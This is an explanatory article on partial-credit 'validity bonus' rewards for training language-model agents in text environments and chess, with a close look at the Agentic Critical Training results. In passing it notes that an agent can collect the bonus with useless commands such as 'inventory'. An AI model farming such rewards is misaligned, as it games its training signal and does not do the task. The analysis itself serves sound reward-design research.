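# Partial credit for valid but suboptimal actions in text and game environments

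## What is partial credit for a valid action?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act, scoring the result with a number called a reward, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. In many text worlds, simulated households and board games, software can also check whether an action is possible at a given moment. Partial credit for valid actions uses this check to set the reward. The best action earns the full reward, any other possible action earns a little, and an impossible one earns nothing. This method matters mostly for language models that act as agents, issuing commands to an environment step by step, or that learn to play chess.

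*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a simulated home that an agent can operate by text. One chore, for example, is to put a clean cloth in a cabinet. The agent reads a goal and a description of the room, types a command such as `open drawer 2`, and reads the reply. The 3,553 training tasks cover six kinds of chore, some of which involve heating, cooling or cleaning an object before putting it away. An attempt normally lasts at most 50 steps.

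Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, print the record of a language model agent failing at this chore after learning only by copying expert demonstrations. At step 7 the agent took the cloth from the countertop, and at step 8 it cleaned the cloth in the sink basin. At step 9 it issued `put cloth 1 in/on cabinet 1`, which failed, probably because the agent had not walked from the sink to the cabinet. ALFWorld's reply to a failed command is "Nothing happens." The agent repeated the command for more than 30 steps, until the episode ended. Shridhar and colleagues had seen the same kind of loop in 2020. The reply gives no reason for the failure, so an agent that always picks its most likely command tends to pick the same one again.

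The command that advances the task at step 9 is `go to cabinet 1`. Several other commands are possible but do not advance it. `inventory` lists what the agent is carrying, `look` describes the surroundings again, and `go to countertop 1` takes the agent back to where it found the cloth.

The *state* is the whole situation at a given step, including where the agent stands, what it holds and what is in each drawer. An agent in ALFWorld sees only part of the state, so a language model works from a prompt with the goal, the latest observation and some recent history. An *action* is one command. The *policy* is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state, and here the policy is the language model. An *episode* is one attempt, from the first observation to success, failure or the step limit. The *admissible set* contains every action that the environment accepts in the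 current state, whether or not the action helps. Environments differ a good deal in how software obtains this set.

Admissible sets can be long. *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Bai and colleagues, 2024) lists all 49 admissible commands for one ALFWorld state in which the agent has to put a cool mug in a cabinet. Of these, 33 send the agent elsewhere in the kitchen, 11 pick up an object other than a mug, and one opens a cabinet that is already open. An agent that has learned to choose only admissible commands has made some progress, but it is still a long way from finding the mug.

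### The three-level reward

Write $a^*$ for the best action in state $s$ and $\mathcal{A}(s)$ for the admissible set. The three-level reward for an action $a$ is then

$$
r(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=a^*\\ b & \text{if } a\neq a^* \text{ but } a\in\mathcal{A}(s)\\ 0 & \text{if } a\notin\mathcal{A}(s)\end{cases}
$$

where $b$ is a small positive number, the *validity bonus*. Liu and colleagues set it to 0.1. (They also subtract 0.5 when the model's answer lacks the tags that mark off the command, but that concerns the format of the answer and not the choice of action.) The alternative is a *pure success reward*, which gives credit only to the best action. At step 9 of the cloth task the two compare as follows.

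| Command | Accepted? | Pure success reward | Three-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| `go to cabinet 1` | yes | 1 | 1 |
| `go to countertop 1` | yes | 0 | 0.1 |
| `inventory` | yes | 0 | 0.1 |
| `put cloth 1 in/on cabinet 1` | no | 0 | 0 |

In practice, the best action $a^*$ is assumed to be the *expert action*, meaning the one in a recorded demonstration or the one that a strong solver picks. Liu and colleagues check for an exact match with the demonstration because they assume that experts generally act better than an untrained model. That is reasonable on average, but it misgrades good actions that the expert didn't take. For example, *ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) is a text environment of elementary-school science experiments. In its demonstrations, the expert boils water on a stove, although building a campfire would also work. An agent that started building a campfire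 would get 0.1, the same middle-level score as an agent that took valid but useless actions.

ScienceWorld has 30 tasks, such as testing whether a metal fork conducts electricity, across 10 topics. Its 25 kinds of action combine with the objects around the agent into roughly 200,000 possible commands per step. Only a small fraction make sense, so requiring an action to be valid rules out far more commands than it would in a kitchen environment with a few dozen sensible moves.

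Researchers often use WebShop, a simulated online store, alongside ALFWorld. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) filled the store with 1.18 million real products and collected 12,087 written shopping requests. The agent types a query on the search page and picks one of the available buttons on every other page. Buying a product ends the episode. The training runs in *GAGPO* (2026) allow 15 steps per episode, compared with 50 in ALFWorld.

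ScienceWorld and WebShop both have partial credit of their own, which is easy to confuse with a validity bonus. WebShop's final reward runs from 0 to 1 according to how well the purchase fits the request. One of Yao and colleagues' examples is a request for black-and-blue sneakers that are waterproof, have soft soles and cost less than 90 dollars, which amounts to two attributes, one option and a price limit. Sneakers that met all four requirements except the soft soles would earn 0.75, but Yao and colleagues count an episode as a success only if the reward is 1. In ScienceWorld, the score rises as the agent reaches subgoals, such as turning on the stove or warming the substance by 10°C. Both environments give this credit for getting part of the way to the goal. A validity bonus is much easier to earn, since the agent gets it every time it uses `inventory`.

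### Why reward an action that achieves nothing?

A reward given only for success can leave a weak policy with nothing to learn from, because every attempt scores zero if the agent never finishes a task. For example, if the task is to put a clean cloth in a cabinet, an attempt that ends with the agent holding the clean cloth near the cabinet scores the same as one that produces only gibberish.

Shridhar and colleagues first tried to train their ALFWorld agent by rewarding it only for completing the goal. The agent had to compose its commands token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and they estimated the probability of producing a grammatical and valid ten-token command by chance at about $7\times10^{-44}$. The agent made no meaningful progress, so they trained it to imitate an expert instead.

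Current language models start with much higher success rates, though these vary widely by model and prompt. Liu and colleagues tested two models on ALFWorld before any training on it. Qwen3-8B solved 50% of the tasks in familiar rooms when the prompt told it to reason step by step. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a model of similar size, solved 12% with that instruction and 0.7% without it. A reward for success alone would give Qwen3-8B plenty to learn from, but would give Olmo very little without the instruction.

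Long tasks make matters worse because the agent has to get many things right in a row. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a toy task in which the agent has exactly $H$ moves to complete a chain of $H$ steps, so a single mistake means failure. A policy that makes the right move with probability $\varepsilon$ each time succeeds with probability $\varepsilon^H$. If it makes its attempts in groups of $K$ and does not improve in the meantime, the expected wait for a first success is at least $1/(K\varepsilon^H)$ groups. With ten steps and groups of eight, this minimum is about 128 groups for a policy that is right half the time and about 1.2 million for one that is right a fifth of the time. ALFWorld allows 50 steps, which leaves room for mistakes, but task length has a similar effect there.

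The validity bonus gives such a policy a reward it can receive sooner. Producing acceptable commands is far easier than finishing the chore, and an agent must produce them to finish it. But the bonus by itself does not reward the policy for moving from acceptable commands to useful ones.

### One decision or a whole episode

The same three numbers can do quite different things depending on what exactly gets a grade.

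In the *single-decision* setting, the training program takes a state from a stored demonstration, gets one action from the policy, compares it with the expert action, and assigns the reward immediately. The program never executes the action, and the next example comes from another recorded state regardless of what the policy chose. Liu and colleagues use their three-level reward in this setting. "Success" here means choosing the expert action, and the policy can receive the validity bonus at most once per example.

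In the *whole-episode* setting, the policy acts in the simulator and lives with the consequences. Each command changes the state or wastes a step, and the agent may end up in situations that no expert ever visited. The training program adds up the rewards along the way into a total called the return,

$$
R=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t ,
$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. Zhai and colleagues train on ALFWorld with a reward of this type: 50 points for completing the task, 1 for reaching a subgoal, and minus 1 for every inadmissible command. Small amounts matter more here because they accumulate. A validity bonus that an agent can earn once per example in the first setting is available up to 50 times in a single ALFWorld episode.

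Credit and blame are also harder to assign to individual actions over a whole episode. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) point out in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* that an ALFWorld episode can run to more than 20,000 tokens, with a reward that sometimes arrives only at the end. The return measures how the whole attempt went, so it doesn't identify which of the 50 commands was to blame.

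### How the reward changes the policy

The training methods discussed here are mostly *policy-gradient* methods. The policy samples outputs according to its current probabilities, and the training program scores them. The program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly so that outputs with better-than-average scores become more probable and the others less so. The size of each adjustment depends on the *advantage*, which is how much better the output scored than the average it is compared with. If the policy never tries an action, training therefore doesn't directly make that action more probable, however good it would have been.

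Methods differ in where the average comes from. Older ones train a second model, often about as large as the policy, to predict the expected score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models for mathematics, introduced a cheaper method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and uses the group's own average. Write $\bar r$ for that average and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how widely they spread. An output with reward $r_i$ then has the advantage

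$$
A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma} .
$$ Every token of the output gets this same advantage, including any reasoning that came before the command.

Say an agent makes four attempts at the cloth task under a pure success reward, and one of them succeeds. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.43, or about −0.58. The next update makes every action in the successful attempt more likely, including any pointless detours, and every action in the three failures less likely, including a good trip to the sink. All three failures get the same −0.58 even if one of them almost succeeded.

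Feng and colleagues partly address this by also comparing the actions that different attempts at a task took from the same state, using the discounted return that followed each action. These comparisons are possible because attempts often pass through identical states. They can separate a good step from a bad one within a single episode, provided that some attempt eventually earned a reward.

If all four attempts fail, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Yang and colleagues stress that the signal from such an *all-fail group* is exactly zero, not just weak. Feng and colleagues' second comparison gives no signal either, because all the returns are also zero. The policy can still improve through groups in which an attempt succeeded, but Yang and colleagues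 found that most groups were all-fail early in training on ALFWorld and WebShop.

How often every attempt in a group fails depends heavily on the starting policy. Groups of eight are typical for models of this size. If all tasks were equally hard, a model with a 0.7% success rate, like Olmo without the instruction to reason, would fail all eight attempts about 94% of the time, compared with 0.4% for a model that succeeds half the time. Both figures are higher in practice because real tasks vary in difficulty and failures concentrate on the hard ones. Larger groups make this outcome less likely, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO runs often use far more samples per prompt than older methods do. But even eight episodes of up to 50 steps each take a lot of compute.

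When no output in a single-decision group matches the expert action, but some are valid commands and others are not, the three-level reward gives the valid ones a higher score. The advantages are then no longer zero, so training makes the valid commands more likely and the invalid ones less likely. Because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, this effect can be much stronger than a bonus of 0.1 would suggest.

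## When can an environment list its valid actions?

The three-level reward needs software that can check, at every step, whether the environment would accept a command. How hard that is depends on the environment and on what "accept" means. Text-game researchers use three tests, and the same command can pass one and fail another.

### Three tests for a valid command

The loosest test is whether the program recognizes the command. A text game's *parser* turns typed words into a game action. Côté, Kádár and colleagues note in *TextWorld* (2018) that a parser accepts any string of characters but recognizes only a tiny fraction of them. Nearly every game has the verb `take`, but only some have `tickle` or `bribe`.

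A stricter test is whether the action's *preconditions*, the facts that must be true for it to work, hold. Most parsers recognize `take leaflet`, but the command fails if the leaflet is inside a closed mailbox. The strictest test is whether the action changes the state of the world. `look` nearly always works but fails this test because it changes nothing.

Treat a state $s$ as a set of facts, write $\mathrm{pre}(a)$ for the facts that action $a$ needs, and write $T(s,a)$ for the state that follows it. The two stricter tests then give

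$$
\mathcal{A}_{\text{pre}}(s)=\{a:\mathrm{pre}(a)\subseteq s\},\qquad
\mathcal{A}_{\text{change}}(s)=\{a\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{pre}}(s):T(s,a)\neq s\}.
$$

*Zork1*, a text adventure from 1980, opens in a field west of a white house, with a boarded front door to the east and a closed mailbox nearby.

| Command | Recognized? | Preconditions hold? | World changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `open mailbox` | yes | yes | yes |
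| `look` | yes | yes | no |
| `examine mailbox` | yes | yes | no |
| `take leaflet` | yes | no | no |
| `glorp mailbox` | no | no | no |

A validity bonus would reward `look` under the precondition test, as in ALFWorld, but not under the state-change test. Jericho, an interface that lets programs play human-written text games, uses the state-change test. Its *Defines* page lists `examine`, `look` and `inventory` as actions that usually do not change the game world. There are exceptions, since some games award points the first time a player examines a clue.

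Neither test is clearly better for setting a reward. The state-change test removes an easy way to collect the bonus, but it also denies credit to an agent that sensibly checks what it is carrying. A change also isn't necessarily progress. For example, `close mailbox` passes the strictest test right after `open mailbox`.

The terms "admissible" and "valid" are not a reliable guide to which actions a list contains. *A Minimal Approach for Natural Language Action Space in Text-based Games* (2023) defines admissible actions as ones that the game is guaranteed to understand and that change the environment, and treats Jericho's "valid actions" as a similar concept. ALFWorld's "admissible" commands, however, include some that change nothing. One has to look at how the software builds the list to find out which actions a bonus rewards.

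### Finding valid actions by trying them

*Zork1* does not include a list of what a player can do in each situation. *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced Jericho, describes a procedure that finds the valid actions by experiment.

Trying every sentence is out of the question. With a vocabulary of 700 words there are about 240 billion four-word commands. Jericho therefore starts from *templates*, command patterns extracted from the game, such as `put _ in _`. A typical game has about 200 of them with at most two blanks each, so filling the blanks with any word gives about $200\times700^2=98$ million commands. For *Zork1*, which has 237 templates and 697 words, the figure is 115 million. That is still far too many to try at every step, so the procedure fills the blanks only with objects that are present:

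1. Identify the objects the player can interact with. Their names come either from the nouns in the game's text or from its *object tree*, an internal record of where everything is and who is carrying it.
2. Save the state of the game.
3. Take a template and fill its blanks with a combination of those objects.
4. Execute the resulting command and check whether the object tree has changed. If it has, add the command to the list.
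5. Restore the saved state, and repeat from step 3 until no combinations are left.

Microsoft's *Jericho Quick-start* lists the valid actions at the opening of *Zork1* as `south`, `open mailbox`, `west` and `north`. The list omits `east` because the door is boarded.

Even with this shortcut, the procedure takes a lot of computation. With ten objects and 200 two-blank templates, there would be $200\times10^2=20{,}000$ commands to execute and undo before each real step. The true number is lower because many templates have one blank or none. An episode of 100 steps could then take up to 2 million trial executions. Almost all of these commands would be invalid, because states in the 27 training games of *Modeling Worlds in Text* (Ammanabrolu and Riedl, 2021) had 17 valid actions on average.

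Jericho has a faster compiled version of the test and can run it in parallel, but researchers still find it slow. *Language Decision Transformers with Exponential Tilt for Interactive Text Environments* (Gontier, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) reports that requesting the list makes the environment much slower. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) excludes agents that depend on the list from its comparison for this reason.

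### Deriving valid actions from the rules

Software that has the rules of its world can avoid this trial and error. Côté and colleagues' TextWorld generates its own text games, so it has a logical rule for every action. A rule for opening a chest, for example, would require that the player is in the same room as the chest and that the chest is closed. It would then replace the fact "the chest is closed" with "the chest is open".

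After every action, TextWorld updates the facts and then collects all actions whose preconditions now hold. Microsoft's *Source code for textworld.envs.tw* shows that it then turns these actions into text commands and removes duplicates. When the player types something, TextWorld looks for an exact match among these commands and returns "Invalid command." if there is none. The list must therefore match what the environment accepts, because the environment checks the player's input against it.

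This is the precondition test, even though Côté and colleagues define admissible commands as ones that change the state. (The TextWorld documentation has a third wording, "all commands relevant to the current state".)

ALFWorld runs on the TextWorld engine, with rules that Shridhar and colleagues wrote in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. To put a cloth in a cabinet, the agent must be holding the cloth and standing at the cabinet, and the cabinet must be open. The agent that got stuck in the cloth task was probably in the wrong place. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also treats ALFWorld's invalid actions as failed preconditions. It assumes that every failure leaves the state unchanged and produces the same reply.

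The list is a more reliable basis for grading commands than the reply "Nothing happens". Shridhar and colleagues use that reply both for failures and for commands that don't change the state, so it doesn't always show whether a command was admissible. *Multi$^2$* (2026) notes that the text version of ALFWorld can supply the list with each observation. According to ALFWorld's starter code, the list isn't available in the 3D version, where each command has to become a series of physical movements.

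ScienceWorld's rules are code attached to each kind of action. The simulator pairs actions with the objects around the agent and keeps the pairs that pass the action's checks, so it keeps `open` with a door but not with a thermometer. This removes most of the roughly 200,000 combinations, though many pointless ones remain.

Chess is the clearest example. A program generates the moves that each piece could make, then discards any that would leave the player's own king under attack. In the starting position this gives 20 legal moves, 16 by pawns and 4 by knights. Because a player can't pass, every legal move changes the position, so the precondition and state-change tests give the same result. The calculation is fast enough to check millions of answers during training.

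### The search box in WebShop

On most WebShop pages, software can simply read off the links and buttons. The search page is different because the agent can type anything.

Liu and colleagues build WebShop's list from the clickable elements on the current page. If the page has a search bar, they add the entry `search[<query>]`, which stands for any non-empty query. Even if queries had exactly five words from a vocabulary of 1,000, there would be $10^{15}$ of them.

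Typed input alone doesn't prevent an environment from listing its valid actions. Jericho's games take typed commands, but their parsers accept only those that fit a limited number of templates and objects. A search engine has no such filter, so it accepts both `search[men's shirts polyester heathers]` and `search[shirt shirt shirt]`, although the first is much more likely to lead to the right product.

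A validity bonus therefore wouldn't work on this page, however the grader interprets the template. If any non-empty query counts as valid, every search earns the bonus. If the grader looks for the literal text `search[<query>]` in the list, no real search passes. Liu and colleagues switched the bonus off for WebShop. A designer could instead restrict it to pages that have only buttons, but the choice of query, which strongly affects the rest of the episode, would still get no partial credit.

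The open-ended query also makes the full reward harder to assign. If the demonstration searched for "black waterproof sneakers" and the model searches for "waterproof sneakers black", the two searches may return much the same products, but a grader that requires an exact match gives the model's query no credit.

### Lists that depend on hidden facts

A finite list also has to be up to date. Opening a drawer makes new commands available, and in one text game that Côté and colleagues cite, a rising tide blocks the player's way after a certain time. The software must therefore recompute the list at each step, which is fast in chess but slow in Jericho.

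Validity should also depend on things the agent could know. Suppose the text mentions a chest but not whether it is locked, and the list contains `open chest` only if the chest is unlocked. An agent that never sees the list gets the bonus in one game and nothing in another for the same sensible attempt, and it has no way to tell the two situations apart. Showing the agent the list would reveal whether the chest is locked.

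In Kriegspiel, a variant of chess in which players can't see each other's pieces, whether a bishop can cross the board depends on pieces the player can't see. A complete list of legal moves would therefore reveal where some of them are. Ordinary chess has a minor version of this problem. Castling depends on whether the king has moved before, which a diagram of the board doesn't show, so a prompt has to state this separately.

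Jericho can leak information in two ways. First, the object tree may contain the names of things that the game's text hasn't mentioned yet. Taking names from the text avoids this but can miss objects. Second, trying commands from a saved state can reveal random outcomes in advance, because the saved state includes the state of the random-number generator, according to Jericho's *Frotz Environment* page. If forcing a door works half the time, a trial run uses the same random numbers as the real attempt, so the command appears on the list only when it is about to succeed. Most of Jericho's games are deterministic, but *Zork1* is an exception.

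### Wrong lists and different wordings

Jericho's lists of valid actions contain mistakes because it infers validity from outside the game. Microsoft's guide calls the lists a "best-guess". Hausknecht and colleagues warn that the procedure misses actions that change only the game's global variables, because these leave the object tree unchanged, though they consider this rare. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the tree itself was incomplete and sometimes incorrect.

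A list of valid actions can also include commands that change nothing. A thief wanders through *Zork1* on his own, and if he moves while a command is being tested, a useless command can seem to have changed the world. Jericho has an option to disconnect such characters from the object tree. Ammanabrolu and Riedl describe valid actions as guaranteed to change the world, but one list they print includes `examine glasses`.

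The effect of leaving a valid action off the list depends on how the training program uses the list. Under the three-level reward, the expert action earns 1 whether or not it is listed, so an omission only means that some other valid action doesn't get its 0.1 bonus. An omission matters much more if the agent may only choose from the list, because it can't take the missing action even when the task requires it.

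Wording causes similar errors even when the list is complete. Many games read only the first six or nine letters of a word, so `northe` works as well as `northeast`. Players can also type `x` for `examine`, and most parsers ignore "the". A grader that compares strings exactly would mark all of these as invalid. Jericho also tries to return unique actions, so its list may contain only one of two commands that have the same effect. In chess, `Nf3` and `g1f3` can be the same knight move in two notations.

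The safest solution is to convert the answer into an action before checking it, as chess software does when it reads a move in either notation. Where that isn't possible, a grader can at least standardize the text, as Liu and colleagues do before comparing a command with the expert's. Some commands are too vague for either approach. In one of Ammanabrolu and Riedl's games, the player carries four candy bars, and trying to examine "candy" displays a prompt to specify which one.

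TextWorld also requires exact matches, but the environment and the grader both apply this rule. A command with the wrong wording fails in the environment, so withholding the bonus correctly teaches the agent that the command doesn't work there.

### Showing the list to the model

A training program can use the list of valid actions only for grading, or it can also put the list in the prompt. Liu and colleagues put it in the prompt when they train a model to judge actions in ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. The model sees the admissible actions and then chooses between two candidate commands. Gontier and colleagues also include the available actions in their model's input.

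A model that can see the list can produce a valid command by copying a line, so it no longer has to work out that it must walk to the cabinet before using it. Côté and colleagues describe an even simpler setup in which the agent outputs a number to select an entry from the list, so any number in range is valid.

Listing the valid actions makes the task easier, but it is still hard. Hausknecht and colleagues compared an agent that picks from Jericho's list with one that assembles commands from templates and vocabulary. Across 32 games, the first averaged 10.7% of the maximum score and the second 6.1%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first agent had 1.6 million training interactions and the second had 1 million. Both were also small networks by current standards. Still, the agent restricted to listed actions missed almost 90% of the available points, so most of the difficulty lay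 in choosing well among them.

A validity bonus is less informative when valid actions are easy to produce. Suppose a training program samples eight answers to the same prompt, and none is the expert action. If each answer has an independent 50% chance of being valid, about 99% of groups contain both valid and invalid answers, which the bonus can separate. If listing the valid actions in the prompt raises that chance to 98%, only about 15% of groups are mixed. In each remaining group, all eight answers get the same reward, almost always 0.1, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns no more than if all eight had scored zero.

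When every answer in a group is valid, the validity bonus has almost no effect on GRPO training, even if one answer succeeds. If one answer earns 1 and the other seven earn 0.1, the successful answer gets an advantage of about +2.65 and the others get −0.38. With a pure success reward, the seven would earn 0, but the advantages would be practically the same because GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation.

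When the list is kept out of the prompt and used only for grading, the model can learn more from the bonus, because it has to work out from rewards which commands are possible in which situations. It can use that knowledge later in an environment that supplies no list. However, learning is harder at first, particularly for a weak model that rarely produces a valid command without help.

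## How is a validity bonus used to train an agent?

Liu and colleagues use the three-level reward in Agentic Critical Training (ACT). Demonstrations contain only the expert's actions, so a model trained to copy them doesn't learn which plausible alternatives are wrong. ACT is a warm-up stage before this training. The model is given two possible actions and earns the full reward for choosing the expert's.

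### From demonstrations to pairs of actions

The full procedure runs as follows:

1. Collect successful demonstrations and split them into single decisions, each consisting of a state and the expert's action there.
2. In each of these states, sample one action from the *initial policy*, which is the model before any of this training. If it differs from the expert's action, store the two as a pair.
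3. Put both actions into a prompt in random order, together with the goal, the recent history, the current observation and the list of admissible actions. Ask the model to think about which action is better and then write out its choice between action tags.
4. Sample eight responses to each prompt, score them, and update the model with GRPO.
5. Train the resulting model to imitate the expert's actions directly, without showing it any alternatives.
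6. Optionally, continue with another round of reinforcement learning.

The alternative comes from the model itself, so it is likely to be a mistake the model would make. Shuffling the two actions stops the model from earning the reward by always picking the first. The reward depends only on the final command, so nobody has to write example reasoning for the model to copy. After training, the agent acts as usual, without a pair to choose from.

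The demonstrations come from a different source in each environment. For ALFWorld, Liu and colleagues ran an agent that Feng and colleagues had trained with reinforcement learning. WebShop comes with recordings of human shoppers, and ScienceWorld comes with reference solutions. These sources provided 10,240 expert decisions each for ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, and 3,071 for WebShop. Each training stage goes through its data three times.

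### Scoring four responses

The reward in the ACT stage is the sum of three terms:

$$
R = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{adm}} + R_{\text{fmt}} .
$$

The accuracy term $R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for the expert's action, and the admissibility term $R_{\text{adm}}$ is 0.1 for any other admissible action. Together they form the three-level reward. The format term $R_{\text{fmt}}$ is −0.5 if the action tags are missing, in which case the other two terms are 0 because the grader has no action to check.

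In the earlier cloth task, the agent is at the sink, holding the clean cloth. The expert's action is `go to cabinet 1`, and we assume the initial policy proposed `go to countertop 1`. The table shows the scores for four possible responses and their GRPO advantages, calculated as if these four formed a complete group.

| Response | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| `go to cabinet 1`, in tags | 1 | +1.57 | +1.61 |
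| `go to countertop 1`, in tags | 0.1 | −0.09 | −0.23 |
| `put cloth 1 in/on cabinet 1`, in tags | 0 | −0.28 | −0.23 |
| `go to cabinet 1`, without tags | −0.5 | −1.20 | −1.15 |

The fourth response names the right action but still gets the lowest score. The third names a command that wasn't one of the two candidates, which the grader allows because it compares the answer with the whole admissible list. `inventory` would also have earned 0.1. "Action 1" would earn 0 because it isn't a command that ALFWorld accepts.

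The bonus makes little difference in this group, but it matters more in a group where no response matches the expert. Training still discourages the trip back to the countertop, though less than it would without the bonus.

The bonus has almost no effect when all eight responses copy one of the two candidates correctly, because the group then contains at most two different rewards. It matters mainly when a group contains both valid and invalid wrong answers, which happens only if some responses miscopy a candidate or name another command. Such mistakes probably become rarer as the model learns the format.

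The all-fail problem is also milder here than in whole episodes, because picking the right one of two actions by chance is much easier than finishing a chore by chance. Before training, Qwen3-8B picked the expert's action in 45% of 400 held-out ALFWorld pairs, slightly below chance. If each response independently had a 45% chance of being right, all eight responses would be wrong in fewer than 1% of groups of eight. The true share is probably higher, because responses to the same prompt tend to agree and the wrong candidate is one the model itself proposed.

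Liu and colleagues switched the bonus off in WebShop because of its open-ended search box, so a wrong action there earns 0 even if it clicks a button that is on the page.

### Results on the three environments

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct by imitation and then reinforcement learning, once with the ACT stage beforehand and once without. They then let the models act on their own in 140 ALFWorld tasks in familiar rooms, 134 in new rooms, 500 WebShop tasks and 149 ScienceWorld tasks. The ALFWorld and WebShop figures are percentages of tasks solved, and the ScienceWorld figures are average scores out of 100, which include credit for subgoals.

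| Environment | Qwen3-8B, no ACT | Qwen3-8B, ACT | Olmo, no ACT | Olmo, ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar rooms | 94.28 | 96.19 | 81.67 | 87.14 |
| ALFWorld, new rooms | 90.80 | 91.54 | 77.11 | 83.83 |
| WebShop | 39.53 | 42.80 | 23.40 | 24.13 |
| ScienceWorld | 30.52 | 34.63 | 12.44 | 21.67 |

The models with ACT did better in all eight comparisons, but the gains varied a lot. Qwen3-8B completed about three more tasks out of 140 in familiar ALFWorld rooms. Olmo's gain on WebShop was smaller than the variation between repeated evaluations, but its ScienceWorld score rose by more than nine points from a base of twelve. ACT added an average of 4.12 points across both models and the three environments (counting only familiar rooms for ALFWorld). Without the final round of reinforcement learning, it added 5.85 points to imitation alone.

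These averages come from three evaluation runs with random sampling, so the reported variation probably doesn't include differences between training runs. This omission matters most for gains of one or two points.

Training a model to choose between two actions also helped it act when it wasn't given options. Liu and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-4B on the ALFWorld pairs they had collected from Qwen3-8B. After the ACT stage alone, with no imitation, it solved 71% of tasks in familiar rooms and 63% in new ones. Before training, it had solved 51% and 30% when told to reason step by step. Much of this advantage disappeared after the later stages, at least in familiar rooms, where the full procedure reached 92.1% with ACT and 91.4% without it.

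The model's reasoning seems to contribute to its choice of action. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the held-out pairs rose from 45% to 86.5% after ACT, and dropped to 80.75% when the model had to answer immediately. Liu and colleagues also replaced the model's reasoning with a plausible but wrong argument for the alternative action. The untrained model then picked the expert's action 2.25% of the time, compared with 50.75% for the model trained with ACT.

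### Was the bonus responsible?

ACT adds training time, pairs of actions, practice in judging them and the validity bonus all at once. Liu and colleagues ran two sets of controls on Qwen3-8B to find out which parts matter. In one set, they trained the models without ACT for just as long. In the other, they kept the same pairs but changed how the model learns from them in the first stage.

| Training stages | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
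|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation twice | 84.76 | 79.11 | 31.40 | 22.01 |
| ACT, imitation | 89.76 | 83.58 | 32.00 | 32.85 |
| Imitation, RL twice | 90.00 | 89.80 | 33.40 | 20.14 |
| Supervised choice, imitation, RL | 94.76 | 92.78 | 37.73 | 30.10 |
| DPO, imitation, RL | 93.57 | 90.05 | 41.40 | 33.56 |
| ACT without reasoning, imitation, RL | 94.52 | 92.54 | 38.47 | 28.12 |
| ACT, imitation, RL | 96.19 | 91.54 | 42.80 | 34.63 |

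Longer training doesn't explain the gains. A second round of imitation left the ScienceWorld score at about 22, whereas ACT followed by one round of imitation reached almost 33. The comparison with two rounds of reinforcement learning favors ACT even more, but it is somewhat misleading because the second round lowered the score from 30.52 to 20.14. Anyone training such a model would have stopped after the first round, so ACT's lead of about four points over the first-round model is a fairer measure of what ACT adds.

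The two controls that use the same pairs are better evidence about the reward's effect, because neither gives a validity bonus in the first stage. *Supervised choice* trains the model to output the correct action when it sees the pair. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) makes the expert's action more likely relative to the alternative, without a reward function. On ScienceWorld, DPO still achieved about three quarters of ACT's gain over imitation and reinforcement learning. Supervised choice did better than ACT in new ALFWorld rooms.

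The third control keeps ACT's reward, including the 0.1 validity bonus, but tells the model to answer without reasoning. It scored 2.4 points lower on ScienceWorld than the model with no ACT stage, while ACT with reasoning scored 4.1 points higher than that model. The bonus alone is therefore not enough to produce the gain.

It is unknown whether the validity bonus contributes anything. Liu and colleagues report no run that removes the 0.1 term or changes its size, even in the revised version of October 2026. Every control replaces or alters the whole ACT stage, so a difference in the results could come from the learning algorithm, the reasoning or the bonus. The paper also doesn't specify the reward for the final round of reinforcement learning. If that reward includes the 0.1 term, the models without ACT also had a validity bonus.

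WebShop has no validity bonus, so its improvement shows that ACT can work without one, but not how well ACT would work without one in other environments. After imitation alone, ACT's advantage on WebShop over equally long training was only 0.6 points, compared with 4.5 to 10.8 points in the other environments. That gap would be consistent with a useful bonus, but in the complete procedure, Qwen3-8B gained more on WebShop than on ALFWorld, which has the bonus. WebShop also had less than a third as many training decisions, used human demonstrations and allowed open-ended searches. Repeating the ALFWorld and ScienceWorld runs with a bonus of 0 instead of 0.1 would test its effect directly.

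A related experiment suggests that rewarding agreement with an expert helps much more than rewarding validity alone. In *ActionOPD*, Yuan, Yi and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3-4B model to handle customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company, using the larger Qwen3-32B as the expert. The small model solved 29.2% of held-out tasks before training, 40.0% after training with a reward for agreeing with the expert, and 30.8% after training with a reward for validity alone. Even in the validity run, the expert's choices determined which of the small model's actions the program executed during training. Yuan and colleagues attribute the poor result to the many groups in which every response is valid and so earns the same reward. However, they replaced the expert's judgment with a validity check, while ACT uses both, so a small validity bonus on top of expert matching could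 still help.

### When another action is just as good

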